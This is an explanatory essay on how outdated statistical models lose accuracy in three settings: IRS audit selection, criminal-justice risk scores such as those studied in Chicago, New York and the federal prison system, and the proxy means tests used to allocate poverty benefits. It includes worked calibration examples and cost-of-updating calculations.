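The IRS judged this system mainly by its no-change rate. A low rate is supposed to mean that the system mostly selects people who made mistakes. But when someone never answers the audit letter, the IRS withholds the refund and records the audit as a change. From 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the system's audits ended because the taxpayer did not respond.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 people. It confirms an error in 40 cases, finds nothing wrong in 30 and gets no reply in 30. The official no-change rate is 30%, but among the 70 people who replied it is 30/70, or 43%. The true share of the 100 who had made no error could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who didn't reply had made one, to 60%, if none of them had.

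Now suppose that a year later the model has become worse at finding errors and better at finding people who don't reply.

| Result of 100 audits | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Error confirmed | 40 | 30 |
| No reply | 30 | 45 |
| Nothing wrong | 30 | 25 |
| Official no-change rate | 30% | 25% |
| No-change rate among those who replied | 43% | 45% |

The official rate has improved, although the IRS confirmed a quarter fewer errors. An agency relying on that rate would conclude that its model was working better.

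A feedback loop could produce such a change. The IRS uses past no-change rates to plan how many audits of each type to do, so types of return that draw few replies have low no-change rates and look like good targets. People may fail to reply because they have moved, read English poorly or lack the bank records to prove their income. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others. The research also listed outdated models among the possible causes of racial differences in audit rates.

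IRS officials acknowledged that some taxpayers who did not reply were probably entitled to their credits, but said that past research had not found many. If they are right, the official rate is close to the true one. An earlier IRS study of the credit, for tax year 1999, handled the problem more carefully, according to Bennett. It published upper and lower estimates of errors, based on different assumptions about the people who had not replied.

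GAO asked the IRS to calculate the no-change rate in three ways: with all audits, without those where the taxpayer never replied, and without any "default" audits, which also include cases where the taxpayer sent too little evidence. These distinctions also matter for the new model. In a pilot, it chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but many of its audits ended in default. The IRS also measured revenue from the pilot audits, as GAO recommends for the whole system. Revenue probably has the same flaw as the no-change rate, since a refund withheld from someone who never replied counts as money saved.

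### Fewer random audits, some chosen with AI

Random audits of credit claims could show how often the claims that the system does not flag are wrong, but the IRS now does far fewer of these audits. The table shows approximate sample sizes from GAO's report on the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time.

| Tax year | Returns | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
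| 2001 | 45,000 | At random within groups |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | At random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | At random, only from claims for certain credits |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | At random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 by the old method, 1,500 at random within AI-made groups, 2,500 by predicted risk |
| 2020 | 1,500 | At random within AI-made groups |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 at random within AI-made groups, 2,500 by predicted risk |

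The rise to 4,000 returns in 2021 is misleading, because only 1,500 of them were chosen at random. Other things being equal, a cut from 14,200 to 1,500 makes the margin of error about three times as wide. The sample used to include more than 2,500 Earned Income Tax Credit claims each year, and the new one has included fewer than 500.

To draw the 1,500, the IRS first uses AI models to estimate each return's risk of error and the likely change in tax. It then groups returns by how much it might learn from them about kinds of error that are new or that it hasn't seen recently, and draws at random from every group. This is a sensible use of AI, because poor grouping makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as the IRS weights each group by its true size.

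The other 2,500 are the returns most likely to produce a large change in tax. Like ordinary audits, they have selective labels, so the IRS can't use them to find what the models have missed. The IRS hopes to make up for the smaller random sample by combining it with the results of ordinary audits. To do that, it would have to estimate how the returns chosen for ordinary audits differ from the rest, and only random audits can test that estimate.

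GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had no documented plan for when and how to update the AI models, and no plan for evaluating the new method. Officials said the new method was still a pilot, but the IRS had stopped using the old one after tax year 2019. That was the only year in which it used both methods, and officials didn't expect complete results from it until late 2024 or soon after.

Because it has few recent random audits, the IRS has had to assume that taxpayers' behaviour stays the same. It projected a $688 billion tax gap for 2021 by applying compliance rates from 2014 to 2016 to the larger economy of 2021. The projection would not show whether people became more or less honest during the pandemic.

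### The IRS's case for fewer

Random audits burden taxpayers the IRS has no reason to suspect. In the 2001 survey, 52% of taxpayers had reported the correct amount and another 11% were wrong by $100 or less, but most of those selected still had to attend an interview and produce records.

Random audits also take staff away from audits that bring in more money. According to TIGTA, random audits used 149 staff years of revenue agents' time on individual returns in fiscal year 2014 and 354, or 22% of the total, in 2016. Time spent on audits chosen by the DIF fell from 830 staff years to 470. In 2016 a random audit took a revenue agent about 43 hours on average, compared with 37 for a DIF audit. At 43 hours each, 14,200 random audits would take about 300 staff years and 1,500 would take about 30.

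The IRS told GAO that it cut the sample because its resources were declining, and that the cut for 2016 was a temporary way to save money during the redesign. A pandemic backlog made the 2020 sample especially small. Officials expect the new method to cost less, bother fewer compliant people and reveal new kinds of evasion sooner. They concede that the smaller sample makes the tax gap estimate less certain and gives them less information about some tax credits.

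The savings of about 270 staff years would allow many ordinary audits, and the IRS can count the revenue from those each year. A weaker formula leads the IRS to audit the wrong people and leaves evasion undetected. These harms are hard to see because the IRS needs random audits to measure them properly.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars in 2022, then took back about $1.4 billion in 2023 and $20.2 billion in March 2024. In a March 2026 report, GAO called for better management of reforms and workforce planning at the IRS to address "severe risks" to its future operations. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent in June, reports that the IRS had yet to carry out 238 recommendations. The IRS had completed one priority recommendation since the previous September.

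The IRS has fixed part of the problem with the AI sampling models. By August 2025, according to GAO, it had written down what to consider when retraining them, and its instructions called for assessing their performance every year. It had also revised some of their inputs after changes in tax law. But officials said in May 2025 that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities. The plan to evaluate the sampling method was still incomplete. The IRS intended to publish its next tax gap estimates in summer 2026, using a new way of estimating what auditors miss.

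Progress on the credit system is harder to judge. GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open in July 2026, but it had last updated its notes on them in January 2025. The IRS then planned to present three versions of the no-change rate at its annual review in June 2025 and to check the custody and parentage databases by July. It also said that its new process for reviewing audit selection models, begun in January 2023, could take three to four years to fully implement. The scoring model it introduced in 2024 may therefore run until early 2027 before that process is complete.

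## Arrest predictions across birth cohorts in Chicago

US courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to hold before trial, how closely to supervise people on probation and which prisoners can earn earlier release. Most of these scores predict a new arrest or a missed hearing. Courts can't check a score by jailing and releasing people at random, the way the IRS checks its formulas with random audits. But in the 1990s researchers in Chicago drew a representative sample of the city's children, and later traced the arrests of about a thousand of them. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used these records in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* to test whether a model trained on one generation could predict arrests in the next.

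### Two generations in one city

The sample comes from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began with children from newborn to age 18. Interviewers visited the children at home three times, about two and a half years apart, and followed up with a random selection of them between 2011 and 2013. Researchers then matched 1,057 people to Illinois arrest records from 1995 to 2020. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group between 1994 and 1996.

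Montana and colleagues trained models on the older group to predict whether police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to the younger group. The smaller model was a logistic regression on six facts that criminologists have long linked to arrest: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, the caregiver's marital status, and whether the caregiver came from an immigrant family. The larger model used the lasso, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting, on 35 facts, including neighbourhood poverty and violent crime.

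| | Six facts | 35 facts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |

Two other methods, ridge regression and random forests, gave similar results. The larger model's AUC fell by only 0.018, which barely revealed the overprediction.

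### How a slope becomes an overprediction

To get the calibration slope, Montana and colleagues fitted a straight line through zero that relates the outcome y (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) to the predicted probability p:

y = b × p + error

The best-fitting slope is b = Σpy / Σp². If the predictions are right on average at every level of risk, b is 1. A slope of 0.53 means police arrested about 0.53 × 40% = 21% of people with a predicted risk of 40%. The prediction is 1/0.53 = 1.89 times the actual rate, an overprediction of 89%. With a slope of 0.64, the ratio is 1/0.64 = 1.56, an overprediction of 56%.

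Because the formula squares p, people with high predictions influence the slope most. Suppose a model gives 100 people a risk of 60% and another 100 a risk of 10%, and the true rates are 30% and 10%. The slope is 0.51, which implies an overprediction of 95%. But the model predicts 70 arrests in total instead of 40, which is 75% too many, and its predictions for the second group are right. The 89% therefore mostly describes people the model rated as high risk, whom a court is most likely to detain.

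The six-fact model overpredicted arrests in the younger generation for every racial group. Its slope was 0.45 for white and other participants (a 122% overprediction), 0.60 for Black participants (67%) and 0.49 for Latinos (104%). For the older generation, all three slopes were between 0.95 and 1. An agency that checked only whether its model treated racial groups alike could therefore miss an error that affected all of them.

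### Who counts as high risk

For some programmes, only who ranks highest matters. To see whether that group had changed, Montana and colleagues trained a second set of models on the younger people and compared the quarter of them that the old and new models ranked highest. Across eight pairs of models, the two top quarters shared an average of 53% of their members (range 44% to 64%), compared with the 25% expected from unrelated rankings.

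Montana and colleagues attribute the disagreement to social change because different methods agreed much better when applied to the older group, with overlaps of 65% to 98%. Those overlaps are probably too high a benchmark, because those models were all trained on the same people and shared the chance features of that sample, while the old and new models were trained on different people. Two models trained on separate small samples would disagree somewhat even if society had not changed. A fairer test would be to split the older group at random, train a model on each half and compare their rankings. The small fall in the larger model's AUC also suggests that its ranking of the younger group was still almost as useful as its ranking of the older one.

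### Why lowering every prediction is not enough

If only the overall arrest rate had fallen, subtracting one constant from everyone's log-odds would repair the old model, as in the flu example. A logistic regression has the form

logit(p) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where α sets the overall level and each β is the weight on one fact. Montana and colleagues fitted the six-fact model separately to each generation and compared the weights. α fell from −0.77 to −1.70. For a person whose other terms add up to zero, this lowers the risk from 32% to 15%.

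Some other weights also changed. In the older generation, people whose caregiver was a first-generation immigrant were less likely to be arrested than otherwise similar people, but in the younger generation they were more likely. The weight on having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68. Subtracting a constant would correct the average but leave these people's predictions too low compared with everyone else's.

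Three of the ten weights differed at the 1% significance level, which is unlikely to be chance. But which weights differ depends on what else is in the model, so the evidence that some relationships changed is much stronger than the evidence that any particular one did.

The weight on low self-control barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.33, but the same level of self-control implied a different risk of arrest. Sampson, in *Marked by Time* (2026), a book based on the same Chicago data, reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. A psychologist who knew only that impulsive teenagers are arrested more often would have been right about both generations but could still have badly misjudged a particular teenager's risk of arrest.

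### What changed in Chicago

Arrests for major types of offence in Chicago fell by at least two thirds from the 1990s. Between 1995 and 2020, drug arrests fell by 90% and disorder arrests by nearly 100%, according to Sampson's essay for Vital City. Arrests fell because young people committed fewer crimes and police arrested fewer people for minor ones. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same sample that found the two causes about equally important. Less drug policing can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out drug arrests gave nearly identical results.

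Sampson also points to falling exposure to lead, which harms children's development. That is plausible, but the prediction study didn't measure how much lead contributed. It found that adding neighbourhood census data from three points in each person's childhood did not reduce the error.

Differences in upbringing don't explain the gap either. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) sorted the same 1,057 people by their pattern of arrests over time. About 88% of the younger generation were in the group with almost no arrests, compared with 74% of the older one. The older generation had 3.0 times the odds of being in the middle group, with occasional arrests, rather than the lowest group, and 4.2 times the odds after adjusting for sex, race, immigrant generation, self-control and family welfare. On those measures, the younger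 generation should have had more arrests than it did.

What the 89% means depends on how much of the change in arrests came from crime and how much from policing. If police stop arresting people for carrying a little cannabis, a model trained on earlier arrests will overpredict arrest even if nobody's behaviour has changed. A judge who reads the score as a measure of danger would also be misled, but the model's error about crime would be smaller than its error about arrest. Nobody can say how much smaller, because the data contain no measure of crime independent of the police.

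### From a sample of children to a courtroom

No court used these models. They predicted arrests up to eight years ahead for a sample drawn from all Chicago's children, most of whom police rarely or never arrested. Court tools score people who have already been arrested, usually cover a shorter period, and rely heavily on criminal records. A criminal record could capture much of what changed between generations, since a young man who grew up in a safer city is less likely to have one.

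Montana and colleagues added arrests at age 17 or 18 to the models and predicted arrests from age 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, which still means overpredictions of 67% and 35%. Using a longer arrest history to predict arrests only from age 22 to 24 gave similar results. The error should therefore be smaller in a tool based on criminal records, but it probably wouldn't disappear. Montana and colleagues call for the same analysis on people already in the justice system.

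The Public Policy Institute of California provides some evidence from outside Chicago. It examined arrests for violent felonies, where police have less discretion than in drug cases. Californians born in 1993 or later had arrest rates 20% to 25% lower than earlier generations. Among 18-year-olds, the rate fell by 47% between 2010 and 2019, while the rate for all adults up to 52 rose slightly. By 2018, an 18-year-old was less likely to be arrested for a violent felony than the average adult, reversing a decades-long pattern. A tool that adds points for youth would be using an outdated relationship between age and arrest.

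But PPIC found that the fall came from fewer people having any violent felony arrest. Those who did have one had about 5% more offences each per year than before, in all generations. A young defendant may therefore be no less risky than one twenty years ago, even though young people in general are less risky. The study of Chicago arrest patterns provides some evidence against this, as it found that the most frequently arrested members of the younger generation had fewer arrests each than their older counterparts.

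Many of Chicago's downward trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on people who grew up in the safest years could underpredict rather than overpredict arrests for the next generation.

### New York's pretrial score

New York City has scored defendants for decades. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit under contract with the city, interviews people after arrest and recommends to judges whether to release them on recognizance, a promise to return. Siddiqi (2004), in *CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, reports that the system in use until 2003 rested on research that the agency had last validated in 1974. Its replacement was in use for about 16 years, until November 2019, though Sampson describes it as unchanged for nearly two decades. Siddiqi notes that the agency had tested it on arrests from 2001, so the evidence behind it was 18 years old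 by the end.

The 2003 tool used six facts: whether the defendant had a working telephone, had a local address, worked or studied full time, expected someone to come to the first hearing, had any earlier warrants for missing court, and had any open cases. Having a telephone probably distinguished defendants much better in 2003 than in 2019, when almost everyone had a mobile.

*CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) describes how two research teams built the successor. They started with 1.6 million arrests made between 2009 and 2015, tested about 2,000 possible predictors and kept eight. They fitted the model to arrests from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on later ones, which is a better check for drift than testing on a random share from the same years. On the same data, the new tool recommended release for 88.4% of people and the old one for 34.8%.

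Most of that jump could have come from a change of policy rather than from the old tool being out of date. The teams chose the new thresholds to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the projected number of missed hearings. The old score would also have recommended release for more people if it had been given new thresholds. Peterson reports that the new score was better at distinguishing people likely to miss hearings from those unlikely to, but a better model built with more data would do this even if the old one had never deteriorated.

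Two shocks affected the new tool within five months. On 1 January 2020 New York State abolished bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and in March the pandemic suspended court appearances. Early results were good. Among released people, 97.7% of those with the top score had attended their hearings, and the rate fell steadily to 36.1% for those with the lowest scores. But about 60% of these cases were unfinished, so some people would have gone on to miss later hearings.

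*Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), the agency's full study, was published in May 2025, five and a half years after the assessment's launch. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that validations on data from 2014, 2022 and 2023 found the tool accurate. This is evidence that a model can stay accurate through a change in the law and a pandemic. The current scores are still based on the 1.6 million older cases and the same number of factors, according to the NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026).

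### When bail reform changes the risk

Koepke and Robinson argued in 2018 that bail reform would make older risk estimates too high, and they called these estimates "zombie predictions". A model trained on data from before the reforms keeps predicting the old rate of missed court dates, even after the reforms bring in text reminders, lifts to court and caseworkers. A judge may then detain someone because of a risk that the reforms have already reduced.

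The argument holds for defendants whom judges would have released under both systems. But reform also changes whom judges release, which can push the observed rate the other way. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. Under the old system, judges released 50 of them, and 15 missed court, so the model learned a risk of 30%. Judges held the other 50 for reasons not in the file, and 45% of them would have missed court if released. After the reform, judges release all 100, and text reminders cut everyone's risk by a fifth. Now 12 of the first 50 (24%) and 18 of the other 50 (36%) miss court, so the overall rate is still 30%.

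The model still predicts 30%, which matches the rate the court observes. A calibration check therefore finds no error, even though the prediction is too high for half of these defendants and too low for the rest. To measure the reminders' effect, the court would need to limit its comparison to the kind of people it released before, or send reminders to a random half of defendants.

New York's validations don't refute Koepke and Robinson's objection, which is about the level of risk, because a tool can pass as accurate by ranking people well. The level matters in New York because judges receive a form that lists an estimated appearance rate for each score. Peterson wrote in 2020 that the agency would revise these rates once it had enough new cases.

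### A yearly check on federal prisoners

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to review, validate and publish the federal prison system's risk assessment tool, PATTERN, every year. PATTERN adds up points for age, criminal record, behaviour in prison and completed courses, and sorts people into four risk levels. Prisoners at the two lower levels can earn extra time off.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The tool's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, close to the 0.75 to 0.79 in the *2021 Review and Revalidation* (2021). Within three years, 9.6% of minimum-risk men had been rearrested or had returned to federal prison, compared with 31.4% of low-risk, 58.9% of medium-risk and 77.5% of high-risk men.

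These yearly checks revealed several problems, most of them unrelated to drift. The first review revealed errors in how the developers had coded and scored some items, and the department rebuilt the tool and adopted the new version in April 2022. A later review showed that the prison system counted people on a waiting list for high-school classes as enrolled, while the developers had counted them as not enrolled. Nobody would find a mismatch like this from the AUC, because it changes a person's score by only a few points.

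The reviews have also repeatedly found errors that differ by race. Among women with the same score for general reoffending, Black women were about 8 percentage points less likely than white women to reoffend, so the tool overstated their risk relative to white women's. For violent reoffending, it understated Black men's risk by about 5 points relative to white men's. The same pattern of general overprediction was already in the data used to develop the tool, which suggests a design fault, though the institute says changing arrest rates may also contribute. Although the reviews have found the problem every year, the institute was still looking for a remedy in 2024, when it called the problem its leading concern.

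Even a yearly review can be years behind. PATTERN went into use in January 2020, but everyone in the 2024 report had left prison before then, and the reviewers calculated their scores later from old records. The tool had been affecting prisoners' release dates for more than four and a half years before any of these reviews included people it had scored while they were in prison. Most of the delay is the three-year wait to see who reoffends. The next group to be reviewed left prison between October 2019 and September 2020, and the reviewers warned that the pandemic and the unrest in summer 2020 might have changed arrest patterns.

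Age may be the item most worth checking. On the scale for men's general reoffending, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none, and 55 points are enough for the highest risk level. If the change that PPIC found in California also holds for people leaving federal prison, that 35-point gap is now too wide.

Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also found PATTERN highly predictive and described their work as the tool's first external validation. But Labrecque and Hester are the consultants who carry out the official reviews, so the study is not independent of those reviews.

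Local courts often use a tool developed elsewhere and have to arrange their own checks of it. The Public Safety Assessment was developed from about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using it. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* argues that local validation remains essential, because districts differ in their populations, court procedures and rules for turning a score into a decision.

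### Judges also learn from the past

Defenders of risk assessment reply that a court without a model still makes predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that New York judges have to guess who will miss court, and that people are very bad at this kind of task. Montana and colleagues accept this point, writing that they do not mean to question the value of these tools and that judges may suffer from cohort bias too. A judge who began work during the violence of the early 1990s may still judge a 19-year-old by the defendants of that time.

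When judges in New York ignore the score, defendants usually end up with less freedom. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) found that from 2021 to 2023 the tool recommended release on recognizance for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, and judges granted it to 25%. For non-violent felonies the figures were 77% and 42%. This gap weakens the case for abandoning a model merely because it might overstate risk, though it doesn't prove the judges wrong, since they may know things that the tool leaves out.

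Another defence is that courts mostly use scores to sort people into risk levels, and that this sorting stays fairly accurate as society changes. The Chicago AUCs support this. Montana and colleagues reply that the harm done by a mistake depends on absolute risk. A model can correctly identify the riskiest tenth of defendants even when nobody in that tenth poses much danger, and a rule to detain the top tenth would still jail them. Sampson adds that detention or a lost job can push people towards further crime, which would make an inflated prediction come true.

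The strongest reason to worry more about the model than about the judge is scale, since one outdated formula can affect millions of decisions in the same direction, while judges' errors vary. It is unknown whether judges adjust to social change faster than agencies update their tools, and Montana and colleagues leave that question for future research. A model's errors are easier to measure than a judge's, because anyone with the records can run the 2003 formula on the defendants of 2019 and count its errors.

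Montana and colleagues recommend more frequent updates, and note that agencies commonly leave tools unchanged for 10 or even 15 years. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training. If each year's cases counted 80% as much as the next year's, a case from five years ago would count about a third as much as a new one. The model would adapt faster but effectively learn from fewer people, so the weights it learned would be less certain. Sampson thinks updating alone won't be enough, and wants models to include measures of the social changes themselves. That is harder, because all members of a generation live through the same changes, and even a study of a thousand people has only a few generations to compare.

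Frequent updating is at least practical for pretrial tools. New York's researchers followed each case for at most 18 months after the end of the year of arrest, so a court could have nearly complete results for 2024 by the middle of 2026. If a model predicts arrests up to the age of 24, complete results aren't available until its subjects turn 25, when courts are already handling cases from the next generation.

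## Poverty scores used to allocate benefits

In low- and middle-income countries, much of the economy is informal, so tax offices have little record of what people earn. A government that wants to pay benefits only to the poorest households has to estimate how poor each one is from things an interviewer can see or check. The usual method is the proxy means test, a statistical model that predicts a household's living standard from its housing, possessions and family size.

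More than fifty countries, with a combined population of over a billion, use proxy means tests, according to *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023).

### How a household gets its score

The government first surveys a sample of perhaps 5,000 to 20,000 households. Interviewers ask in detail what each household eats, buys and uses. The total value per person, called consumption, serves as the ground truth. The interviewers also record 10 to 50 simpler facts, such as what the roof is made of, whether there is a toilet and how many children live there.

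Analysts then fit a model that predicts consumption from the simpler facts. The standard version is a linear regression on the logarithm of consumption per person, c:

ln(c) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is a fact about the household and each β is its weight. Suppose the weight is −0.10 for each household member and 0.30 for owning a television. An extra member then lowers predicted consumption per person by about 10%, and a television raises it by 35%.

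In the next step, the "sweep", interviewers go door to door and record the simple facts about every household that might qualify, without asking the long questions about consumption. These facts form the registry. The software calculates a score for each household, and the programme pays those below a cut-off.

A family's score stays the same until the next update, whatever happens to the family. Monitoring the registry's inputs and scores would show no change in the meantime, because nobody has entered new data. The registry also contains no consumption figures to compare with the scores. Those figures come from full consumption surveys, which low-income countries produce only about once every seven years, according to the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*.

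### What each year adds

Suppose a programme has places for 30% of households. Its error rate is the share of the truly poorest 30% that it leaves out. For each of these households left out, a household outside the poorest 30% gets a place, so the error rate is also the share of places that go to the wrong households. A lottery would have an error rate of 70%.

In their published abstract, Aiken and colleagues report that an up-to-date poverty test has an average error rate of 42.4% in four African countries, and that the rate rises by 1.7 percentage points each year without an update. Governments often promise to update every two or three years but typically take five to eight. A longer draft from September 2023, marked as preliminary, covers Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. In that draft, the error rate starts lower but rises by the same amount each year.

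| Error rate | Up to date | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract, four countries | 42.4% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Longer draft, six countries | 37.1% | 45.6% | 50.7% |

In the abstract, the loss over five to eight years is 19% to 32%, measured relative to the starting error. With the draft's figures, a programme for the poorest 300,000 of a million households would leave out about 111,000 of those 300,000 at first, 137,000 after five years and 152,000 after eight. These figures apply just before an update, and the average extra error over the whole cycle is about half as large.

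To measure the decline, Aiken and colleagues used surveys that followed the same households for five to eleven years. They fitted a model to one round, scored the households using data from that round, and compared the scores with the households' consumption in a later round. The yearly increase varied from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. It varied less with the number of places, from 1.5 to 1.9 points in their later abstract. More complex models, including random forests and gradient boosting, declined in much the same way as linear regression.

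The straight line is also a simplification, because errors grew faster at first and then levelled off. Eight times 1.7 may therefore be somewhat too high. But the surveys followed only households that took part in every round, so they missed new households that no registry has recorded yet.

Teschke (2025), in *How can governments target social policies to those most in need*, reports a more favourable result. In surveys from eight countries on three continents, a proxy means test wrongly included or excluded about 25% of the population, and its performance was "remarkably stable over time".

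The two studies' results are closer than they look because they use different denominators. In a programme for 30% of households, an error rate of 42.4% means that 12.7% of all households are poor and left out, and another 12.7% are wrongly included. Together these make up 25% of the population, the same as Teschke's figure. An increase of 1.7 points a year in the error rate is then only about one point of the population a year, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that is small or serious.

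They also disagree about what the test is for. Teschke points out that a household's measured consumption varies from year to year, partly because of real but temporary shocks and partly because surveys measure it badly. Even a programme with perfect data on everyone's consumption in one year would select many of the wrong households for the next. The proxy means test does much better when Teschke judges it by whether it includes households that are poor year after year and excludes those that never are. This is a good defence of using the test for a long-term benefit, but not for one meant to help families that have just become poor.

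### Old facts and old weights

Aiken and colleagues divide the decline in accuracy into data decay and model decay. Data decay is the error from outdated facts about households. For example, the registry may not show that a family has had two more children or sold its television since the interview. Model decay is the error from outdated weights. If televisions become cheap and poor families start buying them, a weight of 0.30 on television ownership overstates how well off an owner is, even if the registry is up to date.

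Model decay is concept drift. The draft calls data decay a covariate shift, but the usual check for covariate shift could miss it. If 1,000 families replace a thatched roof with a metal one and 1,000 others switch from metal to thatch, the country's mix of roofs stays the same, but the registry is wrong about 2,000 families. Changes like this are common. Aiken and colleagues cite a study in Rwanda where at least one registry fact changed for 99.9% of households within four years, and household size changed for 87%.

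To separate the two kinds of decay, Aiken and colleagues also tested combinations in which the facts and the weights were of different ages. If the facts are u years old and the weights v years old, they estimate the extra error as

extra error = 1.85u + 0.65v + γuv

in percentage points, for a programme that covers 30% of households. Data decay therefore adds about three times as much as model decay. The last coefficient, γ, is negative, which is why the total is less than 2.5 points a year and flattens out over time.

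The negative term means that updating only the model's weights would not reduce the error. After five years without any update, the extra error is about 8.5 points. A new sweep with the old weights would reduce it to 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 points, but new weights with the old facts would leave 1.85 × 5 = 9.25 points, because the old weights at least match the period that the old facts describe. An agency that retrains its model on a new survey and leaves the registry alone could truthfully report that it has updated its poverty test, and the same poor families might still be left out. Teschke also found that updating only the model brought little improvement, but found the same for updating only the facts, which conflicts with the result here.

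The ratio of three to one applies to programmes with a fixed number of places, where only the order of households matters. The two kinds of decay contribute about equally when the test is judged by how much of the variation in consumption it explains. Old weights seem to distort the predicted level of consumption more than the ranking, as with the heart surgery model whose AUC held steady while its predictions drifted. Model decay would therefore probably do more harm in a programme that pays everyone whose predicted consumption is below a fixed sum.

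### How often to update

Updates are late mainly because they are expensive. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a sweep costs about $31 million in the median country. The median cost per registered household, in dollars adjusted for local prices, is $13.31 for a sweep and $3.33 for the consumption survey needed to refit the model. They compare these costs with the cost of errors in the same units, calculated as the extra error rate multiplied by the average benefit per registered household.

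In a simplified version of their calculation, an agency updates both the facts and the weights every T years, and the error rate rises by 1.7 points a year in between. With a benefit of B dollars, the yearly cost is

16.64/T + B × 0.017 × (T − 1)/2

The first term is the cost of the surveys spread over the cycle, and the second is the average amount that is misallocated. For B = $200, the costs are as follows.

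| Years between updates | Surveys | Benefits misdirected by decay | Total per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.64 | $0 | $16.64 |
| 2 | $8.32 | $1.70 | $10.02 |
| 3 | $5.55 | $3.40 | $8.95 |
| 5 | $3.33 | $6.80 | $10.13 |
| 8 | $2.08 | $11.90 | $13.98 |

Three years is the cheapest interval, but two or five cost only about a dollar more. The full calculation allows facts and weights to be updated at different intervals and accounts for the errors levelling off. The recommended interval is then one to two years above about $250 per registered household, two to four years between $80 and $250, and six to ten years below $80. Aiken and colleagues conclude that most of the real programmes they examined should update every one to three years.

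These thresholds use the average over all registered households. If 30% of them receive money, $80 per registered household is about $267 per recipient household. For a programme with small payments, updating every eight years may therefore be a sensible choice rather than neglect.

The calculation counts a misdirected dollar as one lost dollar, whoever should have received it. When Aiken and colleagues gave more weight to money that reaches the poorest, yearly updates became worthwhile for all programmes paying more than $60 per registered household. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) compared spending on surveys with spending on more recipients in Ethiopia, and the result also depended on the weight given to the poorest. They assumed a programme that had data on 20% of households and paid $100 to 5% of them. Its money was already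 well divided for reaching as many poor households as possible, but if reaching the very poorest counted for more, it should have spent more on data and less on recipients.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also cite a review in which the median registry covered only 21% of a country's households. A programme can't individually score households that aren't in the registry, so for many poor families, being missing from it may matter more than having outdated records.

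An agency can measure how fast its own test is losing accuracy without a full sweep by surveying the consumption of randomly chosen registered households, much as the tax service uses random audits. The surveys that Aiken and colleagues list cost between about $49 per household in Kyrgyzstan and $298 in Yemen. At those rates, 2,000 interviews would cost roughly $100,000 to $600,000, though small surveys usually cost more per interview. Each estimate of the error rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Two checks five years apart should reveal an increase of 8.5 points, and the agency could then decide when to pay for a full sweep.

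### Inputs that do not move in a crisis

All of this assumes that households change gradually. When incomes collapse suddenly, the facts in a poverty test can be up to date and still fail to show the loss. A family that loses its earnings in March has the same walls, schooling and number of children in April. It may also still have its television, because possessions are hard to sell when many others are trying to sell theirs.

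In *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026) tested models that estimate a country's poverty rate between full surveys. These models use much the same inputs as a proxy means test but aren't used to decide who receives benefits. The researchers trained four types (linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and deep learning) on one survey and applied them to a later one in which the true poverty rate was known.

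| | Poverty before | Poverty after | Estimates from slow-moving inputs | Linear regression with fast-changing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, after the COVID-19 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

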